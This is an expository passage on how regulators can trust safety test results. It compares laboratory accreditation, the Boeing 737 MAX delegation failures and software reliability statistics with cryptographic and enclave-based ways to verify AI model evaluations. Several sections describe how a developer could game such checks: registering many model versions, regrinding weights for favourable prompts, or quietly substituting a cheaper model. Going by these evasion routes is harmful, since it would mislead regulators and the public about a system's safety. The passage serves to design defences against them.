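
The 35 per cent came from a survey of the industry, and the estimated saving is proportional to it. The OECD considers the figure conservative, since a country is unlikely to accept 65 per cent of data that other countries produced by different methods. But the estimate measures only how much testing the system avoids, so a fraudulent study that all 45 countries accepted would count as a saving. Mutual acceptance would spread a bad report as easily as a good one, so its value depends on the inspections behind it.

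### Accredited laboratories

When a builder buys steel bolts, the supplier sends a certificate from a testing laboratory showing what load they can carry. The international standard for such laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to be impartial, to use suitable methods and competent staff, and to work out how uncertain their measurements are.

The standard also requires traceability, meaning an unbroken chain of calibrations from the instrument to a recognised reference, usually the national standard for that unit. Suppose the laboratory checked its testing machine against a reference gauge, a calibration company checked the gauge against a better one, and a national institute checked that one. Each step adds some uncertainty. If the steps contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

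√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 per cent.

The builder doesn't need to trust the laboratory's gauge, because he can trace its calibration to a body with no stake in bolt sales.

An accreditation body sends experts to watch a laboratory's staff at work, and it accredits the laboratory only for the tests the staff have shown they can do. Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory whose machine reads 5 per cent too high will stand out, even if its staff are honest and its own repeated measurements agree perfectly. The comparison can therefore catch errors that a rerun with the same faulty scorer would repeat.

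Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another. Since 2001, members of an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation have recognised each other's accreditations, so a certificate from an accredited laboratory in Korea should be as good in Germany as a German one.

Accreditation is better at catching incompetence than deceit. Assessors who visit by appointment see how well staff can do a test, but staff may not do it that way the rest of the year. In 2017 Randox Testing Services, an accredited forensic laboratory in Britain, told police that staff at its Manchester site might have manipulated data from drug tests. The police had to review around 10,000 cases, many involving drivers accused of taking drugs.

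### When the manufacturer acts for the regulator

A maker of bolts or pesticides can send its product to an outside laboratory, but hardly anyone outside Boeing could test a Boeing airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check a whole design, so it delegates much of the work. Boeing's engineers run the tests and write the analyses, and other Boeing employees, authorised to represent the FAA, judge whether these meet the regulations. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme. Most foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval.

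Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's input and, in both crashes, acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that MCAS implemented its requirements correctly. Those requirements called for the nose to go down when the sensor failed. A tester who counted only departures from the requirements as failures could have run MCAS thousands of times and truthfully reported none.

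Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. In 2020 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need, said they did not.

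The House transportation committee found that Boeing employees also did not pass on information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Regulators' guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

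The FAA's representatives had the access that outside evaluators of AI companies ask for. They worked in the building, knew the engineers and could read the documents. But they were not independent, since Boeing paid and promoted them, and the international panel saw signs that some had come under undue pressure. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have a separate employer, which removes part of this problem. A report can also go out of date even when everyone involved is honest. An official who had read an accurate description of MCAS in 2015 would have been wrong about it a year later unless somebody had told her that it had changed.

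A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that can alter an aircraft's path without the pilot's input, and requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf. Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and the European regulator conducted its own review and test flights before letting the aircraft return to service.

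### A hundred million hours without a failure

Some suppliers would rather rely on their product's years of use than test it. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that cool a chemical reactor when it overheats. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 3, a function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. A supplier may claim that existing software is "proven in use" at that level, citing its records of how the software performed for customers in place of test results.

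Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants an assessor to accept an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function. He has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. By Ladkin and Littlewood's own table, 30 million hours would be enough for 95 per cent confidence and 46 million for 99 per cent. The standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires ten times as many, apparently because it is set for the lower end of the SIL 3 range, one failure in 100 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood think that putting such numbers into the formula and reading off a safety level generally won't work, however large the numbers, although they say many developers want to do it.

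Part of the difficulty is defining a single trial within the client's 100 million hours of operation. An operating system's state depends on what has happened since it started, so Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the only plausible independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and that its input is everything the system received during that run, including the timing. Almost no such input sequence will have occurred twice, and the logs will contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

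The length of the runs matters too. A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years, so the record must come from many machines. Daniels and Tudor observe that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that any of them would last for two. In 2015 the FAA warned that all of a Boeing 787's generators could shut down after 248 days of continuous power because a counter in their control software would overflow. That failure would never appear in month-long runs, no matter how many machines were used.

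The client must also show that his new application will supply the same distribution of inputs as the old ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood call it a mystery how anyone could do this in practice. Their demand for identical distributions is stricter than necessary. If the probability of every set of inputs changes by at most δ from the old use to the new, the failure rate can rise by at most δ. But a client who claims less than one failure in 10 million hours must show that δ is also smaller than one in 10 million, and no one could establish that from a log. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, the requirement is much less strict.

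Software can also be affected by conditions that nobody thought to log. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Its record might have been excellent, but only because it had always run where the signal was available.

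Finally, someone must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any hidden by another fault. If a customer restarts a frozen machine without reporting it, the record will be missing a failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that service records can sometimes support a reliability claim. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants start from the same state each time, react to a short series of readings and then reset, so their runs can be independent. The formula can then apply if the other conditions hold. The assessor should therefore ask for documents that establish each condition, and give the count of hours little weight without them. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown an assessor that software meets the reliability its SIL requires.

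Software with a good record can fail in a new setting, as it did on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4 had ever reached at that stage, which produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff.

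An AI developer that points to a year of trouble-free use is making a proven-in-use claim. Unless its product remembers earlier conversations, the developer is in a better position than the client in one respect, because each conversation starts from the same state, much as the nuclear protection system does. But the developer's records of failures are likely to be far worse, because a user who gets wrong medical advice may never find out, and one who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it.

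### What AI testing has so far

First, these industries share an agreed test method, which a body other than the tester wrote before the test. AI has the beginnings of one. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a specification in 2022 for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things, and they have been preparing a series on testing AI systems more generally. NIST, the American standards institute, has issued guidance on evaluation statistics, which would help a regulator interpret a reported failure rate. But the guidance is voluntary and does not define what counts as a harmful answer.

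Other industries also have someone who checks the tester. In AI, such accreditation exists mainly for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit it. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited auditor in January 2025. Such a certificate is like a finding that a laboratory has a working quality assurance unit. It is some evidence that the company assigns responsibility for risks and keeps records, but it contains no failure rate and does not prove that a model is safe.

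Accredited testing of AI products is well established in a few narrow areas. Laboratories accredited by the US government under ISO/IEC 17025 try to fool face-recognition systems with photographs and masks, and count how often the systems are fooled. This works because everyone agrees what counts as a failure, and the laboratory can make the masks itself. Accrediting a laboratory to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice would be harder, because two competent laboratories might disagree about half the borderline answers.

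The most demanding scheme is the EU's Machinery Regulation. From 20 January 2027, it will require a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. One example might be a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes for this assessment. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer vouches that the rest match it. It can also approve the manufacturer's quality system as a whole, or examine every unit.

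The first route suits a product that stays the same, so it fits an AI component only if the component is re-examined after updates. The second partly resembles aviation's delegation, because the manufacturer does the checking and an outsider judges whether its procedures are good enough. Locherer and colleagues note that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear which products the rule covers.

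Locherer and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as giving notified bodies further powers over high-risk systems. These bodies could look at the training data, ask for more evidence, gain access to the model, and require the manufacturer to retrain the model if it proved inadequate. An EPA inspector has less power than this. But the dates for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

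Approval also requires people who know how to assess the system. Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic method for assessing AI safety components, and they cite a warning that there may be too few such bodies. Without an agreed method, a notified body has no settled way to decide whether a manufacturer's answers are good enough.

### What is missing

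AI testing has no counterpart to traceability, which links a laboratory's gauge to a national standard. An AI developer's scorer applies the developer's own instructions. The nearest substitute would be a reference set of answers that a public body had graded carefully, with the disputed ones marked. Any scorer could then grade the set, and the regulator could see how many harmful answers the scorer missed. The public body would have to keep some of the set secret and replace it often, or developers could tune their scorers to the known answers. Proficiency tests could work the same way, but the AI safety institutes did not design their joint exercises for this purpose.

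There is also no general rule that requires AI developers to sign a test plan in advance, keep a schedule of every evaluation and preserve the raw answers for an inspector. This gap would probably be the easiest to close. IBT's successors have to store tissue slides and paper notebooks for years, whereas an AI developer's computers can save prompts, settings and answers automatically. But the developer also controls those computers, so an inspector would need some assurance that the log was complete, which is harder to give for a file than for a room of cages she can count.

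The MAX inquiries suggest that developers should have a duty to tell those who rely on their test results about changes. A regulator who approved an AI model based on 3,000 tests would need to know when the developer altered the model, gave it new tools or learned from its own staff that an assumption behind the tests was wrong. The developer should tell her directly, in writing, because an agency can fail to pass information between its own offices, as the FAA did. Annual inspections would not be enough for a product that changes every few weeks.

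An American company that gave a regulator invented AI test results could face criminal charges even without a new AI law. Prosecutors convicted the IBT officials of mail fraud and false statements under laws that were not specific to laboratories. But prosecutors need evidence, and at IBT they had raw data that contradicted the reports. Unless developers have to keep such data, a regulator may suspect that a developer's figures are false but be unable to prove it.

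No agreement yet obliges one country to accept another's AI safety tests. Companies would welcome one, for the same reasons that pesticide makers value the OECD agreement. But the OECD published its test methods and laboratory rules in the same year that it began the data system, and by then American regulators had several years' experience of laboratory misconduct. If governments accepted each other's AI tests before they had agreed on methods or inspected any testers, a regulator in one country would be relying on a developer in another, with only a formal approval in between.

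## The view that cryptography can replace trust in the tester

The regulator still has to trust someone if she relies on inspectors, accreditation bodies or foreign agencies. Cryptographers would instead have her check the result by calculation. If the developer publishes the right data in the right order, she can check on an ordinary computer that a particular model passed the tests, without seeing the model.

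### A fingerprint and then a draw

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer that publishes its model's fingerprint can therefore keep the file secret but can't later pass off a different file as the original.

The 3,000 tests could then go like this:

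1. A public authority publishes a procedure for generating prompts, a program for scoring answers and a limit on the failure rate.
2. The developer enters its model's fingerprint in a public register that nobody can backdate.
3. Later, a public source such as a lottery draw produces a random number, and a published program turns it into 3,000 prompts.
4. The developer runs the model on these prompts. Where the model picks words at random, it uses numbers derived from the same draw, so the developer can't repeat a prompt until it gets a better answer.
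5. The developer publishes the number of failures and a proof that the model with that fingerprint, the prompts and the scoring program produce that number.
6. The regulator regenerates the prompts and checks the proof.

Because the fingerprint comes before the draw, the developer cannot look for a model that passes those particular prompts. It also cannot choose prompts that its model handles well, because they are drawn at random. Similarly, an author who had to announce 221 before anyone drew the four checks would have about one chance in 1.8 million of passing it off as prime.

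The developer can run as many private tests as it likes beforehand, since the bound depends only on the fresh draw. It could still register 14 versions and advertise the one that passes. But the regulator can count the registered versions and ask for more tests. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of the 14 below 5 per cent, she would need about 5,630 clean tests of each instead of 3,000.

| What the regulator has to accept | What could replace the developer's word |
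|---|---|
| The tested system is the one people use | The fingerprint, with further proofs for answers that users receive |
| The inputs are independent draws from a stated distribution | A public random number that appears after the fingerprint |
| The scorer caught every failure | A proof that the agreed scoring program ran, though not that it was right |
| The developer reported all the results | A register in which every fingerprint needs a result |
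| The tests resemble real use | Nothing in this protocol |

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The proof in step 5 has to convince the regulator that the developer ran an enormous calculation correctly. Much of that calculation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method for checking such a sum without adding up the terms.

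A small example uses the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so they add up to 9. The developer can prove this total as follows:

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 7x + 1. The regulator tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 5. The developer's formula gives 36, so the developer must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 36.
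3. The developer sends f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. She tries 0 and 1 again and gets 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. She picks a random value for y, say 3. The formula gives 58, and she confirms it by working out f(5, 3) herself.

A developer that claimed a false total would have to send a false formula in the first step. The true and false formulas are two different straight lines, which cross at most once. Unless the regulator picks the point where they cross, the developer must then defend another false total, and the regulator will almost certainly catch it by the end. In real systems, the regulator picks from so many numbers that the developer has practically no chance of escaping by luck. Checking a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

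In a real proof, the last step depends on the model's weights, the numbers set by training. If the fingerprint is designed for this, the developer can supply the one value the regulator needs and prove that it is consistent with the fingerprint. With some further masking, the regulator learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

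### Convincing people who weren't there

An exchange like this convinces only the person who picked the random numbers. A developer that knew the regulator would pick 5 could claim a total of 18 and send 6x + 6, which gives 6 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 1. At x = 5 the false formula gives 36, the same as the true formula, so the developer could complete the remaining steps honestly. Someone reading a transcript would find no mistake in the arithmetic but couldn't tell whether the regulator had picked 5 at random or agreed on it with the developer.

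The developer could go through the exchange with each recipient separately, but Ngo and Kim (2026) point out in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that the developer may not want to do so more than once. Everyone else would then have to trust the one person who took part.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way around this in 1986. The developer computes each random number itself, by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't know the number before settling on a formula, and changing the formula changes the number. An agreed list, such as the digits of π, lacks this protection because the developer can read it before choosing what to prove. Any reader can recompute the hashes, so the developer can publish the whole proof as one file.

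A dishonest developer can still try many false formulas in private and hope for a lucky number. That is hopeless when the chance of success is extremely small, but it would work if the developer used the same method to choose the 3,000 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. The developer could keep making trivial changes to the weights, each of which would produce a new fingerprint and new prompts, and would need about 20 attempts on average to get that result. The prompts should therefore come from a random draw that the developer doesn't control.

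The method also relies on the hash behaving like a random choice, which it does only approximately. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, for one standard kind of proof, someone who designs the program being proved can rig it so that a false result passes. A regulator should therefore be wary of letting the developer write that program.

### Proofs about data

Proving that a calculation was done correctly doesn't show that the result is good. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) imagine a client who pays a company to train a model. The company could prove that it ran the promised training program, but it may have used poor data, or the program may have produced a bad model anyway. They ask whether the company could instead prove the model's quality to a client who has much less data.

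The client can estimate the model's error rate from a modest sample. It is harder to find out whether another model of the same type would have done much better, since an error rate of 15 per cent might be excellent for one problem and terrible for another. For one family of simple models, described by d thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues found a protocol that lets the client check that a model has at most about twice the lowest possible error. The check takes the client about √d examples, while learning such a model takes about d. If d is 10,000, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The company points out pairs of regions where no model in the family could classify both correctly, and the client checks that the regions contain as much of the data as the company says. For another family, they proved that checking takes about as many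 examples as learning.

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur had begun similar work in 2018 on properties of distributions, such as how evenly a population is spread over N categories. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives a protocol for checking almost any property that a computer could compute in reasonable time from a full description of the distribution. The checker needs about √N samples, whereas measuring the property without help can take nearly N.

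But the checker always needs some samples of her own. Chiesa and Gur proved that she needs about √N samples even to confirm that a distribution over N categories is uniform, meaning that every category is equally likely. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The checker already knows what an honest partner would say about a uniform distribution, so she could play both parts herself. If the protocol needed fewer samples, she could therefore test uniformity alone with fewer than the proven minimum. Other claims can take far fewer samples to check. For example, she can confirm that a distribution is far from uniform with a fixed number of samples, however many categories there are.

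The argument about uniformity also applies to failure rates. Suppose a regulator can sample real uses of a model but sees only whether each one failed. She knows what an honest developer would say about a model that never fails, so she could produce the developer's replies herself. Talking to the developer therefore can't reduce the roughly 3,000 samples she needs to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000.

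Ngo and Kim get larger savings for long analyses in which each question depends on earlier answers. The number of samples the analyst needs grows roughly with √k, where k is the number of questions, but the number a reader needs to check the published results on her own data grows only with the logarithm of k. If her check succeeds, the result is valid for her data, even if the analyst used different data. This would help a hospital check a developer's long analysis against its own patients, but a single failure rate is only one question.

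### How long a proof takes

A regulator can check these proofs in seconds, but producing them is slow. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could prove benchmark scores for many kinds of model without revealing their weights. Each proof took less than three seconds to check. Producing one took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 weights, but 2,781 seconds per output token for a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. At that rate, 3,000 tests with one-token answers would have taken about 97 days to prove on one machine.

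Later systems handle much larger models. Xia and colleagues collected their reported speeds but warned that differences in hardware and settings make them hard to compare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is especially close to the regulator's purpose, since it lets a developer prove how well a committed model does on inputs an auditor chose.

| System | Size of model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
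| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics processor |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | Ordinary server processor |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | One A100 graphics processor |
| Attestable (a company) | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 graphics processor |

The zkLLM figure is for a single pass through the model. A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, so *DiFR* (2025) estimated that proving one 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. At that rate, 3,000 answers would take nearly 150 years. More recent systems prove a whole answer at once. If zkLLM could do this without slowing down, one processor could prove the 3,000 answers in about 28 days, and 28 processors could prove them in about a day.

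Attestable's figure is the most impressive in the table but has the weakest support, because it comes from the company's own blog post and has not been peer reviewed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) said such proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights. If Attestable's claim is right, that judgement is out of date, but other people need to test the claim. The *zkLLMPoT* figure also needs to be confirmed on a complete run, because it is the sum of separate measurements of individual operations on artificial data.

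Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest giving users their answers immediately and proving them later. A regulator's test can tolerate even more delay, since an approval can wait a month. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the developer commits to a record of the calculation and then reveals only parts of it. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. But the developer has to reveal some of the weights, and an error in a part that isn't revealed could go unnoticed.

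The systems that Xia and colleagues measured begin by rounding a model's numbers to whole numbers or fixed decimals. If the developer then offers the public the original model, the regulator has a valid proof about a slightly different one.

### Sealed hardware

Special hardware can avoid most of this work. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves like this:

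1. The enclave starts a published program, and the chip signs a statement to that effect.
2. The developer and auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in its model, and the auditor sends in the tests and scoring program, all encrypted.
3. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed result with the fingerprints of the model, tests and scorer.
4. When people use the model, it runs in another enclave, which refuses to load a model with a different fingerprint. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit.

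Cryptography would let an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the tests. This would ease the conflict between protecting trade secrets and keeping tests secret, which independent testers otherwise have to manage through contracts and clean rooms.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave rented from Amazon, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and this lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of prompts in the enclave, and the uncompressed model gave them to 2.6 per cent outside it, a difference of about one answer in 500.

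The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. At those speeds, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly four days instead of 50 minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. (The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, which seems to leave out the cost of the enclave.) Even so, the 3,000 tests would cost only about $35. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, though in 2025 such processors could not yet work together on one large model.

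The regulator now has to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have broken into enclaves in several ways, such as observing side effects of the computation and making two memory addresses point to the same place. Schnabl and colleagues reply that the developer could run the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a forger would have to break into all of them. But this would make the model easier to steal, since a thief would need to break into only one.

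### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the authority's procedure generates only easy prompts, the developer can prove only that its model passed 3,000 easy tests. A defender of the protocol can reply that the authority published the procedure before the developer registered its model, so critics can at least see what the tests covered, which they often can't do with an ordinary report.

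Scoring is a harder problem, because the developer can prove that it ran the agreed scoring program even if that program misses half of all harmful answers. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested whether AI judges are biased by knowing whose answers they are grading. Seven models scored answers to 58 questions, first without knowing which model had written them and then with its name. Some scores changed considerably, but only three of the 36 comparisons in the two main tables were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Pardasani and Singh propose that each judge publish a fingerprint of its score before learning the name. That would stop a judge from changing its score afterwards, but the score could still be wrong, so the regulator still has to grade some answers herself or have people she trusts do it.

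To check which model people are using, South and colleagues would let users challenge an answer, and the provider would then have to prove that the model with the registered fingerprint produced it. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in 100, about 300 random challenges would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The provider can't switch to the registered model only for challenged answers, because the challenge comes after the answer. But a model can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the check has to distinguish this harmless variation from a substituted model, which is the purpose of *DiFR*.

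The fingerprint must also cover more than the weights. A provider could keep the same model but change its standing instructions, remove a safety filter or connect it to new tools, and users would get a different system with the same fingerprint. If the developer includes all of these in the fingerprint, any change to them will produce a new one. The regulator won't be able to tell from the fingerprint whether the change matters, but she will know that the system has changed, whereas key FAA engineers said they did not know that MCAS had.

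## The view that test statistics can only be part of a larger safety argument

Cryptography could assure the regulator that a model passed 3,000 tests, but 3,000 tests support only a modest claim. Many safety engineers think no test could be long enough for the most dangerous systems. They treat test results as one part of a safety case, alongside evidence about the system's design and what would limit the harm if it failed.

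### A billion hours without a failure

The target most often quoted for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) regard this as less extravagant than it sounds. If one such system on each of 1,000 airliners just met the target, the fleet would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in its 30-year life, and each airliner has many such systems.

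Nobody can establish that figure by testing in advance. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, a 95 per cent bound would take three times as long, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would need 34 years, which is longer than the fleet would fly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from the expected wait for a single failure. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.14 million years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

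Bayesian statistics leads to much the same conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failing. She would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

The testing time needed also depends on how often the system acts. Flight-control software reads its inputs ten or more times a second, so testers can't test it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system acted only once a day, and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take about 16 months. Few real-time systems act this rarely, but one that acts only in emergencies comes closer than an autopilot does.

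### Repairs and duplicate programs

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement may save less time than engineers hope. Reliability-growth models do this by using the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable a program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

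Testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs early in debugging and on less than 0.08 per cent five repairs later. Butler and Finelli estimated that if it kept improving at the same pace, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

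Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

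John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently in 1986, by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if the assumption were true, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in 4 million inputs, but they fail together once in 4,000.

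According to Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton calculated from the same experiment that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. But to claim an extremely low failure rate, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

A developer that puts a safety filter behind its model has a similar problem. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and the developer wants to show that the filter misses at most one in 100 of these answers. The filter would have to catch about 300 harmful answers without missing any, and the developer would have to run about 300,000 ordinary requests to collect that many. Together, the two rates would imply that a harmful answer gets through at most once in 100,000 requests. The developer could have shown the same thing by running 300,000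 requests through the whole system and finding that no harmful answer got through. The developer could collect harmful answers faster by provoking them, but the filter might catch provoked answers more or less often than ordinary ones.

### How regulators treat the figures

Aviation regulators do not use a failure rate for software. DO-178C, the guidance for developers of airborne software, sets out how thoroughly they must specify, review and test a program, depending on how serious its failure would be. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that meeting these requirements does not give the software a failure rate. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of development because the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

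Daniels and Tudor think experience has vindicated this approach, because in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed under DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that this is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. Defenders of the approach would have to show that most of these systems really achieved one failure in a billion hours and that following the guidance was the reason, then estimate the chance that the next system will do the same. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper gives a way to make that estimate. If all n earlier systems met the target, someone who started with no view would give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. Even after 20 successes out of 20, the next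 system would have a 1 in 22 chance of missing the target.

Aircraft software has an excellent record. In the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, one contributor estimates that the critical computers on aircraft like the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours. But demonstrating this took hundreds of millions of hours in service, so the first passengers flew without that evidence.

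IEC 61508 gives statistical testing a larger role. It includes an advisory table of failure-free hours and recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. But most developers who use the standard also rely on its recommended design practices. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that the standard's users still had not agreed what failure rate anyone could claim for a system on the basis of those practices.

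In the early 1990s, the designers of Britain's Sizewell B reactor wanted its main protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the 1 in 1,000 figure based on the production process and extensive analysis of the code.

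Separately from the licensing process, the electricity company also volunteered to test the system on 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 per cent confidence in 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider what to do if such a test fails and engineers repair the fault. Repeating the same test would be too lenient if the failure came early, because an early failure suggests a poor system, and even a poor system will eventually pass given enough attempts. They would require another 5,635 demands without a failure if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the test.

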